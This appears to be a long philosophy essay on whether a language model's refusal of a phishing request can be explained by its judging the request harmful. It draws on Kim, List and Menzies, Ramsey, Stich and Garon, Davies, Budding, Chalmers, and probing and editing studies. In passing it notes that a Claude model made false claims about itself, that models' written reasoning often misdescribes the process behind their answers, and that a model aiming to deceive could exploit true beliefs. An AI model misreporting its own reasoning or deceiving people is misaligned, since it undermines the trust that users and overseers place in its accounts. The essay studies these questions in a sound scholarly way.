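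A judgement of harm passes Woodward's test as a cause of the model's refusal if the model would write the phishing email without it. Kim's supporters will object that removing the judgement also changes the activations, which may have caused the refusal on their own. We could move the barometer's needle without changing the air pressure, but under premise 2 nobody can change the judgement without changing the activations.

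Woodward answers that we shouldn't try to hold the activations fixed, because they are what the judgement consists of on this occasion, whereas air pressure causes the storm independently of the barometer reading. That seems right, but it won't persuade anyone who already agrees with Kim, because they can describe every successful intervention on a judgement as an intervention on the activations that realise it.

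Woodward also discussed a real case in which scientists read intentions from brain cells. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech wanted to let paralysed people control machines by intending to reach for things. They recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach, and wrote a program that used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firings have the same average. When a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit, is the cause its intention to reach there, or the exact sequence of firings that realised the intention this time?

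The philosophers List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), think the intention is the cause. They build on Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things and only at red things. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, and anything crimson is also red, so by the exclusion principle its being red caused nothing. Yablo thinks the cause was the target's being red, not its being crimson. If you told a friend that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson, they might expect it to ignore a scarlet one. Yablo requires a cause to be **proportional** to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

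### Two counterfactuals

List and Menzies turn proportionality into a test. The presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if and only if both of these are true:

- (i) If *F* were present, *G* would be present.
- (ii) If *F* were absent, *G* would be absent.

In one of their examples, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and cures anyone who takes at least 150 mg. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions for being the cause of her recovery. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg wouldn't have cured her, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because she would also have recovered on 200 mg.

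David Lewis's standard theory of such conditionals makes the first one true whenever *F* and *G* are both present. It would then be true of "more than 50 mg", because the patient took more than 50 mg and recovered. List and Menzies avoid this by also considering situations that differ from the actual one only in ways that don't matter, such as one in which a similar patient took 100 mg.

Suppose now that all three patterns in the invented model, *a*, *b* and *c*, lead to a refusal. You ask for a phishing email, *a* occurs and the model refuses. The judgement passes both conditions, since any of its realisers would have led to a refusal, and without the judgement the model would have written the email. Pattern *a* was sufficient for the refusal, but it fails the second condition because it didn't make the difference. Without it, the model would have had *b*, or less often *c*, and would still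 have refused.

List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. It happens when the effect would still occur after some small change in how the higher-level property is realised. Exclusion can also go upwards. If the pigeon's trainer had rewarded it only for pecking at crimson, the target's being crimson would make the difference and its being red would not.

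Sometimes properties at both levels make a difference. If even the slightest change to pattern *a* would have ended the refusal, and removing the judgement would have ended it too, then both the pattern and the judgement pass the test. List and Menzies conclude that even an exclusion principle about difference-makers isn't true by definition. It holds in only some systems, so we have to check each one.

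The test can also pick out something we have no psychological word for. In the original version of the invented model, *c* never led to refusal. If *c* could easily have occurred, the judgement fails the first condition and *a* fails the second. Having *a* or *b* then makes the difference.

The result depends heavily on the claim that without *a* the model would have had *b* or *c*. One could instead suppose that without *a* the request would have been for a soup recipe. List and Menzies admit that they make an assumption here, and defend it by pointing to how people talk about causes. We readily say that a shot at point-blank range caused a death, because the victim would have died even if the circumstances had been somewhat different. Lewis imagined writing a reference that gets one candidate a job, so that a rival moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom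 eventually dies. Without the reference that person would never have existed, and so would never have died, but hardly anyone would say that the reference caused the death, because almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection.

This is a fair description of how people talk, but in a network we can be more exact about what "without *a*" means. If an experimenter replaced *a* with the activations from another harmful request, the judgement would remain and the model would still refuse. If they used the activations from a request for soup, the judgement would disappear and the model would comply. Pattern *a* therefore makes a difference to the output only in the second comparison. So we have better grounds for saying that the judgement is a cause than for saying that *a* isn't one.

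Kim answered that by "cause" he meant something that generates or produces its effect, which he thought was a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has said clearly what production is. If it means being sufficient for the effect in a wide range of circumstances, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant, even though the pill makes no difference.

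The example is a good reason not to equate production with sufficiency. But production is less mysterious in a network than in a brain, because we can list the multiplications and additions that turned one set of numbers into the next. Someone who uses "cause" to mean production can sensibly say that *a* caused the refusal and the judgement didn't. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake distinguishes an exclusion principle about sufficiency from one about difference-making, and people can easily misunderstand each other if they have different principles in mind.

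### A rule about passwords

Suppose we add a crude backup rule to the invented model. When none of the three patterns occurs, the model refuses if the request contains any word on a list that includes "password". The model now refuses every request it takes to be harmful, and the rule also makes it refuse 20% of harmless requests.

You ask for the phishing email again. Pattern *a* occurs, the model refuses and the backup rule never runs. It seems obvious that the model refused because it judged the request harmful. But if you had asked for an honest email reminding staff to change their passwords, the model would not have judged the request harmful, and the backup rule would have run, found the word and produced a refusal anyway. The judgement therefore fails List and Menzies's second condition, so strictly it made no difference to the refusal.

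The psychological state still programs for the refusal in the strict sense, since all three of its realisers lead to one. According to Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), a property makes a difference if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the absence of the effect. The state meets the first condition, but the backup rule prevents it from meeting the second.

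On this definition, the judgement isn't a difference-maker for any request, because the model can also refuse requests it doesn't judge harmful. List and Menzies' definition is a little less strict because it considers only similar situations. The judgement could therefore still make the difference when someone asks how to build a bomb, provided the nearest harmless request contains none of the listed words.

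Pettit thinks the program model offers a simpler reply to Kim. Pattern *a* produces the refusal and the judgement programs for it, so the two have different roles. We don't have to decide what would have happened without *a*, and we don't have to reject the exclusion principle if "cause" means "produce". But Kim's conclusion still holds in that sense of the word.

Programming gives the better answer about the phishing email, but it doesn't always. As we saw, taking a request to be harmful *on a Tuesday* also programs for refusal, yet it isn't a difference-maker, because the model would have refused on Wednesday too. List and Menzies's test also has an awkward result. It implies that giving the patient exactly 150 mg didn't cause her recovery, even though that was the dose she received.

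The two ideas support different predictions about a model's behaviour. If the judgement programs for refusal, the model should keep refusing when a user rewords or translates a harmful request, as long as it still judges the request harmful. If the judgement also makes a difference, the model should help when the user removes the harm from the request. The second prediction matters to a developer who receives complaints about refused password reminders. In the invented model, training the network to judge harm more accurately wouldn't fix the problem, because the backup rule would still trigger refusals.

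Once we know how the model behaves in all these cases and which activations fed into which, Kim could still deny that the judgement was a cause, List and Menzies could call it one whenever it made the difference, and Pettit could call it causally relevant. They would mostly be disagreeing about the word "cause", since they would all expect the same behaviour from the model.

### "It's just predicting the next token"

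Outside philosophy, the most familiar argument similar to Kim's is that a language model can't have judged anything because it only predicts the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call arguments of this type *etiological* because they appeal to causal history. This can be the history of the model, such as how developers trained it, or of a particular output, such as the arithmetic that generated it. Either is supposed to show that the model's behaviour is poor evidence of a mind.

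The arguments also differ in how much they claim. Some conclude only that we don't need a mental state to explain the behaviour, and others that the mental state couldn't be there at all. That gives four kinds, with examples adapted from Grzankowski and colleagues:

| | We don't need the mental state | The mental state is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Models describe conscious experiences because they learned from text in which people describe them. | Models never learned language by sharing thoughts with a listener, so they can't understand it. |
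| **Mechanism** | Next-token prediction fully explains why models seem to assert things, so they needn't have beliefs. | Only a body can feel pain, and multiplying matrices doesn't involve one. |

Kim's argument is closest to the bottom left, although Grzankowski and colleagues use the word "exclusion" for the right-hand column.

They say that an argument in the left-hand column has to show that the explanation without mental states is better than the one with them, and that the two compete, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second.

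It is harder than it looks to show that computational and psychological explanations compete. Neurons explain why your arm moved, but most people don't conclude that you had no reason to move it. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out beliefs must either say the same about neurons or explain why models are different. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers do say the same about neurons, for reasons like Kim's. They also quote Jerry Fodor, who said it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something weren't literally responsible for his reaching for it.

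Explaining an output by the model's training doesn't obviously compete with explaining it psychologically either, as the discussion of the redescription fallacy suggested. Grzankowski and colleagues add that next-token prediction covers many tasks, so learning it may well include learning to reason. For example, to predict what comes after "2 + 2 =", a model has to do the arithmetic or remember the answer.

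People usually argue that the computational explanation is better because it is simpler to do without mental states. But simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation only if the two are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues use the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally puts something away, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the test is to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also do well on other tasks that need this ability. If it passes by matching superficial patterns, small changes to the story may make it fail. We can't work out which result to expect just from knowing that the model predicts the next token.

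List and Menzies's test shows more clearly what is wrong with the slogan. A model predicts the next token when it refuses to write a phishing email, but also when it writes a training slide on how to spot one. So it isn't true that if the model is predicting tokens, it refuses. Citing token prediction to explain a refusal is like citing oxygen in the air to explain why one house burned down and its neighbours didn't.

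An explanation that cites the exact activations usually includes far more detail than the refusal depended on. But a less detailed explanation can compete with "it judged the request harmful". For example, "it refused because the request contained the word 'password'" is about as specific as the psychological explanation. It predicts that the model will refuse to write an honest reminder that mentions passwords, but will help with a phishing email that avoids the word. If the model does both, the presence of the word explains the refusal better than a judgement of harm does. Sceptics would do well to argue for alternatives of this kind.

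Grzankowski and colleagues reply to the right-hand column that we seldom know what a mental state requires. Cognitive scientists still dispute whether feeling requires a body. Models may also learn to represent what a listener thinks, since part of their training rewards answers that people are expected to prefer. These points defend psychological explanations against a quick dismissal, but they don't show that a particular model judged a particular request harmful. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training may compete with consciousness as an explanation of why models say they are conscious.

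### What lies under the word

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Henry Shevlin (2026), who co-wrote that paper, discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called "justaism", the habit of saying that a model is "just a" this or that. He answers it with the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for studying any system that processes information. For example, at the *computational* level, the purpose of a person's sense of temperature is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. At the *algorithmic* level, it compares how fast warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors are firing. At the *implementational* level, it consists of nerve cells in the skin with connections through the spinal cord to the brain. A complete account at one level doesn't make the others false. Shevlin says the same of language models, where next-token prediction is a computational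 description and matrix multiplication an algorithmic one, and neither settles whether a psychological description also applies.

Shevlin takes a different view of what models say about themselves. If a chatbot says it feels happy, we already know why it might talk that way, because it learned from people who do. This explains how the model came to produce such sentences, rather than describing the same process at another level. If the model also happened to be happy, that would look like a coincidence. Shevlin mentions a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine, which promised to deliver goods in person wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The same caution applies to the reasons models give for refusing.

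Shevlin also thinks that the "just a" arguments contain a useful idea. Around 4% of people, by some estimates, report little or no mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. Many of them can still tell whether two drawings show the same object rotated, which most people do by picturing it. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind of it, because imagery means doing such tasks in a certain way. Shevlin calls a concept like this *deep*. Nausea is deep too, since it involves particular bodily processes. Whether a *shallow* concept applies depends much less on how a system works inside, and Shevlin includes belief and desire in this group. The English verbs "swim" and "fly" differ in the same way, since few people would say that submarines swim, but we do say that aeroplanes fly.

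If judging is a shallow concept, a model could judge a request harmful through activations quite unlike anything in a brain, and patterns *a*, *b* and *c* needn't have much in common. The deeper the concept is, the more easily a discovery about the network could show that the model wasn't judging, however well it behaved. Most people wouldn't say that Block's look-up machine judges anything, so the concept can't be completely shallow. But they would probably say that his Martians judge things, so it can't be very deep either.

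## How closely must inner causes match the explanation?

If belief is as shallow a concept as Shevlin thinks, a system can have beliefs without any particular internal organisation. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) took nearly the opposite view in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that ordinary talk about beliefs commits us to a specific claim about what goes on in our heads, and that this claim is false of some neural networks. They concluded that if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs.

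### Forgetting where the keys are

Ramsey and colleagues think we make three assumptions about beliefs, which they together call **propositional modularity**. The first is that beliefs are *functionally discrete*, so a person can gain, lose or use one belief while most of the others stay as they were. For Ramsey and colleagues, we show that we assume this when we easily understand a story in which Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The second is that beliefs are *semantically interpretable*, which means that each has a content, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator. The third is that beliefs are *causally active*, which means that they help to produce other beliefs and actions.

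In another of their examples, Alice wants to send some e-mails from her office and also wants to talk to her research assistant there. We assume that she may have gone in this morning only because of the second desire, although the first would have been enough on another day. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume that he reached this conclusion from one of these beliefs or from both, and that there is a fact about which of these happened.

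Alice's case resembles Davidson's poisoner, but Ramsey and colleagues get more out of it. Davidson needed the reason to be a cause. They think the two desires must also be separate states, so that one can be at work while the other is idle. Their argument then goes like this:

1. Ordinary psychology assumes propositional modularity.
2. Some neural networks store everything they have learned in the same weights, so they have no separate state for each proposition.
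3. If a network of this kind is the right account of human memory, nothing in a person fits the ordinary description of a belief.
4. When nothing in a better theory resembles the things an older theory talked about, we should conclude that those things don't exist.
5. So if human memory is a network of this kind, there are no beliefs.

They defended only this conditional conclusion and thought it too early to say whether human memory is such a network. They also limited the argument to networks proposed as accounts of thinking itself. It wouldn't apply to a network that was just the machinery for some more orderly process, as transistors are for a word processor.

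Step 4 is less certain than it looks. Chemists gave up on caloric, the fluid that was supposed to make things hot, because nothing in the new theory of heat resembled it. But Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, and nobody concludes that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which of these cases a new theory resembles is a judgement call. Beliefs may be like the planets, in that people really have them but are mistaken about how the brain stores them.

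### Sixteen facts in four units

To illustrate step 2, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify sixteen propositions about animals as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They coded each proposition as sixteen digits, with 11000011 for dogs and 00001111 for having fur. Sixteen input units received the digits, four hidden units processed them, and a single output unit produced a number near 1 for "true" or near 0 for "false". Training continued until every true proposition scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1. The network also correctly classified some propositions that weren't in its training set, such as "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

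If each unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, a network of this size has 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connection weights, and many of them contribute to every verdict. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a role in a particular verdict. By contrast, psychologists drew older models of memory as diagrams in which each proposition had its own node, so removing one node would delete "Cats have paws".

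They then trained a second network in the same way, but with a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Other networks, trained on a few more or fewer propositions, would differ just as much. All of them would store the information that dogs have fur, yet they would have nothing in common that a researcher could describe in terms of weights and units.

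This comparison doesn't show whether someone could add a fact about fish to the first network and leave the rest of its knowledge alone. Two networks trained on the *same* sixteen propositions would probably also have very different weights if they started from different random values. To find out, we would have to try to change a single fact in one trained network.

### Separate states in shared units

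Critics looked for discrete beliefs in the network's activations. When the first network reads "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Every other proposition produces its own set of values, so the belief that dogs have fur may be this pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you hadn't thought about it until now. A pattern of activation lasts only while the network is processing the input, and their network can have only one pattern at a time.

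The critics could say instead that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues object that, in a network like this, one such disposition can't be active while another is inactive. Nothing in the network would then correspond to Clouseau using his belief about the hotel and ignoring his belief about the train.

They are right that a lasting belief can't be a passing pattern of activation, but this objection doesn't apply when we say that a model refused because it judged a request harmful, since that judgment happened at a particular moment. Language models also keep a separate list of activations for each token, so they aren't limited to one pattern at a time. Suppose a prompt mentions both the closed hotel and the missing train, and the model concludes that the butler is lying. Researchers could replace the activations for the words about the hotel,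 then those for the words about the train, and see which replacement changes the conclusion. Clouseau's question therefore makes sense for facts in the prompt, even if what the model learned in training is spread across its weights.

Discreteness might also appear only at a higher level of description. A word processor can scatter the parts of one sentence across a computer's memory, making it hard to find from the memory addresses, yet still delete that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code of this kind in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they want critics to show that one is likely.

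We can remove one feature from a network without changing another, even when the same units encode both. For example, a network with only two units might encode how harmful an email is along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and how formal it is along the direction (0.8, −0.6). If an email's activations are (2, 1), the value for harm is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the value for formality is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. To remove the harm, we subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both units have changed and the value for harm is now 0, but the value for formality is still 1.

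The trick works perfectly because the two directions are at right angles. A network with 4,000 units has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and researchers suspect that networks encode many more features than they have units. If they do, some directions overlap, so removing one feature slightly disturbs others, and features are discrete only to a degree. That is probably compatible with ordinary psychological explanation, since Henry's beliefs aren't perfectly separate either. If someone tells him that the keys are in the refrigerator, he will probably stop believing that they are in his jacket.

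A more radical reply is that ordinary psychology never required discreteness. Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, treat it as a theory purely about the functional roles of beliefs and desires. The Taj Mahal has no beliefs because it doesn't satisfy this theory. We have unusually strong evidence that people satisfy it, because every day we see them respond to their surroundings and pursue what they want. On this view, a belief doesn't need its own separate part of the system, just as Dennett's chess program didn't need a line of code about its queen.

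This is a good answer to the claim that there may be no beliefs, because we can be more confident that Alice wanted to see her assistant than of any theory of how memory works. It helps less in explaining why she went to the office. If people can act on one desire and not on another they also have, that is part of the role that desires play, and a system in which this could never happen would fail to satisfy part of the theory. If Jackson and Pettit dropped that part, Alice would still have both desires, but nothing would make it true that she went to see her assistant and that the e-mails had nothing to do with it.

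### One rule, three abilities

A related question came up in the study of language. People follow grammatical rules they can't state, and many sets of rules fit what they say equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked in what sense a speaker could be guided by one set rather than another. Gareth Evans suggested an answer in 1981, and Martin Davies later developed it.

Evans imagined a language with only a hundred sentences, each made from one of ten names and one of ten predicates. One theory has a hundred rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has a rule for each name and each predicate, plus one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings. According to Wright (1986), Evans took such rules to describe speakers' dispositions, so the right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states underlying those dispositions. A speaker *tacitly knows*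 a rule for the name "John" if a single state is involved whenever they understand any of the ten sentences about John. A speaker who understands all ten, but through a separate state for each, doesn't tacitly know that rule.

Davies's version of the condition applies to more than language. If a theory derives several abilities from one rule, the condition requires a single inner state to be a common cause of those abilities.

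Take the rule that an email designed to trick people out of their passwords harms them. Together with a second principle, it yields each of three abilities:

- refusing to write such an email (the model doesn't help people do harm)
- warning a user who has received one (the model warns people about what could harm them)
- answering "yes" when somebody asks whether the email could hurt anyone (the model answers truthfully)

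Suppose that two models have all three abilities. In the first, one state registers the harm and feeds three further processes. The second has three separate routes from the email to the response, with nothing in common. Disabling different parts of the models would have these effects:

| Disabled part | Refuses? | Warns? | Answers "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, in either model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
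| First model: the shared state | No | No | No |
| First model: the link from that state to refusing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second model: the route to refusing | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are the same, so we can't tell which model we have from the loss of one ability. We need to know how often the abilities disappear together. If random damage disables any given part 10% of the time, independently of the others, the first model will lose all three abilities at least 10% of the time, and the second only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in a thousand.

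Damage that stopped a model from reading English would also remove all three abilities, so the test should check that the model can still discuss ordinary emails and refuse to help with bombs. If it can't, the damaged part did much more than register this harm. Developers could also test the explanation by teaching the first model to answer "yes" about a new kind of scam. If the training works by making the shared state respond to that scam, the model should start refusing to write it too. The second model would need to be trained separately for each ability.

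The Evans–Davies condition requires more than program explanation does. In the invented model with three patterns of activation, *a* and *b* both amounted to taking a request to be harmful. Suppose *a* occurs for requests about phishing and *b* for requests about bombs, and they lead to refusals by separate routes. It can still be true that the model refused each request because it took it to be harmful, but the two refusals would not come from a single piece of tacit knowledge.

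### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models. She places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge, such as an entry in a database, and mere conformity to a rule. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to both a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils, in that its answers fit both. It would have tacit knowledge of one of these rules only if something inside it corresponded to that rule.

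Davies set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, a condition easily met by a system that reads and writes sentences. Second, inputs whose answers depend on the same fact must be processed through a common cause, so one mechanism should be involved whenever the answer depends on the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Third, those inputs must share some physical property that causes the network to process them alike.

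Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition, because such a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that the network represent similar inputs by nearby points in activation space. Nearness alone doesn't guarantee that the network processes two inputs the same way, so her case depends mostly on experiments. But when two prompts contain the same word, she may not need the weaker condition, since a language model starts from the same list of numbers for that word in every sentence. She does need it for paraphrases with no words in common.

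Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues. They first corrupted a model's activations so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time and found that certain modules in the middle layers were important for bringing "Paris" back. They then edited the weights of one such module so that the model would put the tower in Rome. The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and had relatively little effect on unrelated facts. If the model had merely memorised separate sentences, the edit should have affected only the sentence they used.

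The mathematics of the edit helps to answer Ramsey and colleagues. One step in the module multiplies a list of activations **k** by a matrix of weights *W*. The edit adds a second matrix, built from two lists **u** and **c**, so that the output changes from *W***k** to

*W***k** + (**c**·**k**)**u**.

The editor chooses **c** so that **c**·**k** is large when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and close to zero for most other subjects. Nearly every weight in the matrix may change, but the output changes noticeably only for the Eiffel Tower. A difference can therefore be spread across many weights and still concern mostly one fact.

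It is harder to say whether the model had a common cause for this fact *before* the edit. The edit writes in a new answer as well as damaging the old one, so a strong enough signal for "Rome" might override a dozen separately memorised sentences, as long as they all passed through the edited module. Budding also reports that when Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits in other places were about as effective, so the tracing method may not locate the fact. She adds that the common cause may extend over several layers and that some edits failed to generalise or affected unrelated facts. She discusses only one early model, GPT-J, and calls the evidence preliminary.

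Chalmers (2025) mentions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could use that belief whether asked about the tower or about Rome. The edit seems to have changed something narrower, closer to a rule about what to say once the Eiffel Tower has been mentioned. Similarly, editing what a model produces for "cheese" may leave "fromage" unaffected, since the model seems to handle the two words separately. What the edited model has could still be tacit knowledge, since Davies's condition always applies to a particular set of abilities, but saying that it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would lead us to expect abilities it lacks.

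### A log of thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to describe how AI systems work in terms of *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing, wanting or supposing it. He thinks finding concepts in a network isn't enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a war, researchers also need to know whether it believes that a war has started or wants to start one.

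Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are currently active, from *dispositional* ones, which a system has even when it isn't using them. For example, you still believe that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep. In a neural network, he suggests, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. This avoids the kangaroo problem, because lasting beliefs don't have to be found in temporary activations. He also denies that a system needs internal sentence-like symbols, or an architecture built around beliefs and desires, to have beliefs or desires.

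Chalmers gives both mechanism and behaviour a role. Davidson's interpreter worked out people's attitudes from their behaviour, whereas the philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about them. Chalmers follows Lewis and starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. Like Millière and Buckner, he then works out what a state represents from the information it carries and how the system uses it. Information is a good guide to what perceptual states represent but a weaker one for concepts such as democracy, and how the system uses a state often fits several interpretations. Behaviour matters because it is part of a state's use, as in Stalnaker's definition of desire.

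His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the aim of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the aim of making that move. An extended version would also record reasons, by linking an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. A list without links could be accurate even if the attitudes on it shared most of their machinery, but each link is a causal claim and so has to meet the matching-structure demand.

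Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Editing and probing usually require researchers to choose a proposition in advance, so they would miss a thought nobody expected. They also work much better for beliefs than for goals. Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's activations as a short list of active features, can find unexpected concepts, but they don't usually show how the concepts combine into a proposition. Reasoning that a model writes out is already in sentences, but it often misdescribes the process behind the answer and omits much of it. There is also no complete theory of what gives an inner state its content.

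A full log of attitudes might also be infinite. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that either Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers takes this as a reason to log only active or important attitudes. It is also a reason not to require a separate inner state for every belief, because a finite brain or network could not contain infinitely many.

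### When to ask for a mirror

The best policy is to require inner causes to match only the relations included in the explanation. "It refuses because it's cautious" and "it thinks that Paris is the capital of France" include no relations among inner states, so requiring inner causes to mirror them is too strict. "It refused because it judged the request harmful" includes one, between the judgement and the refusal, so something that amounts to the judgement must have helped to produce the refusal. But the network doesn't need to have noticed a deception first and inferred the harm from it, because the explanation doesn't include that step.

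It is reasonable to require inner causes to mirror an explanation when the explanation describes how the model produced its output. If we say that the model concluded that the butler was lying *because the hotel was closed*, the information about the hotel must have led to the conclusion. If we say that a single understanding of harm lies behind the model's refusals, warnings and answers, they must have a common cause. Causal abstraction is a precise way to test such claims. And if we say that the model refused because of the harm and not because of its provider's policy, there must be two states or processes that can each change without the other. Otherwise a developer who relaxed the policy, confident that the model would still refuse to write phishing emails, might find that it now writes them.

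## How can experiments identify an inner cause?

To find out whether a model refuses phishing requests because of the harm or because of its provider's policy, a developer might start by training a probe on the network's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Even if the probe gets 97% of new requests right, the network's later layers may not use the information it detects. The words of a request carry information about whether it is harmful, or nobody could have labelled the examples, and the activations carry a great deal of information about the words. We should therefore expect a good enough classifier to detect harm from the activations either way.

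Part of a probe's success may also come from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and found that probes could learn those too (cited in Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*). Elazar and colleagues later found no correlation between how easily a probe could read a property and how much the model relied on it.

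### Truth and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes did well on their data, which included no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of chance, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that had only learned which words tend to go together would fail in this way, since "Paris" goes with "capital of France" whether or not there is a "not" in between.

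Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid using labels by searching the activations for a pattern that is consistent, as beliefs should be. If the pattern marks a statement as true, it should mark the statement's negation as false. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. Many properties other than truth are consistent in this way, such as being believed by most Westerners.

More data would help but can't remove the problem entirely, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and the truth about these seldom differs from what experts believe. Probes for harm have the same problem, because the clearest examples of harmful requests also break the provider's policy.

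Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark included negations from the start. They found that the direction that best separated true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about the same cities. One of their explanations was that models track the truth of different kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth. They also changed the activations to see how this affected the model's behaviour, which a probe alone can't show.

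### Conditions for a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Each condition suggests an experiment, and the three are close to the ones that Millière and Buckner require.

A probe can test for *information* about a property if the developer separates that property from others that usually accompany it. To test for information about harm, the test set should include polite requests for phishing emails, rude requests for soup recipes, and harmless requests that the policy forbids.

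To test whether the model uses the information in a pattern, researchers change the pattern and check whether the output changes to match. If they change it to represent a request as "harmless", the model should comply rather than produce gibberish.

The best evidence of *misrepresentation* would be a set of mistakes that the pattern explains. For example, a model might refuse honest requests for password reminders, then stop refusing them when researchers correct the pattern.

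Herrmann and Levinstein wanted conditions for something closer to a belief, and proposed four:

- *Accuracy*: the state should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. The test uses settled facts, in the way that someone learning an unknown language from its speakers would start with whether it's raining and leave monetary policy for later.
- *Coherence*: the state should respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing any of the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't.
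- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work across subjects. Researchers could fit it on cities and then try it on plants.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state in deciding what to write.

They illustrate use with a person who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model should recommend the umbrella. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends the newspaper instead, the state was guiding its advice. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a state that affected only true-or-false answers would fail it.

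Even so, the prediction depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model whose goal was to deceive you would also do better with true beliefs, and would use them to recommend the apple.

Uniformity is less plausible than the other requirements as part of what a belief *is*. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because researchers can't do much with a state that they have to find afresh for every topic. A model that represented harm in one way for phishing and in another for explosives would fail this requirement, at least until someone found a method of reading both, but it could still satisfy the some-realiser demand.

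### Swapping one number in a sum

These conditions apply to one state at a time. To test an explanation with several steps, we need to compare the whole explanation with the network. Causal abstraction is an exact way to do this.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for each one, which computes its value from the values of other variables. For example, someone might claim that a network adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* by adding the first two and then adding the third. The claim is a causal model with the rules

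*S* = *a* + *b* and *Y* = *S* + *c*.

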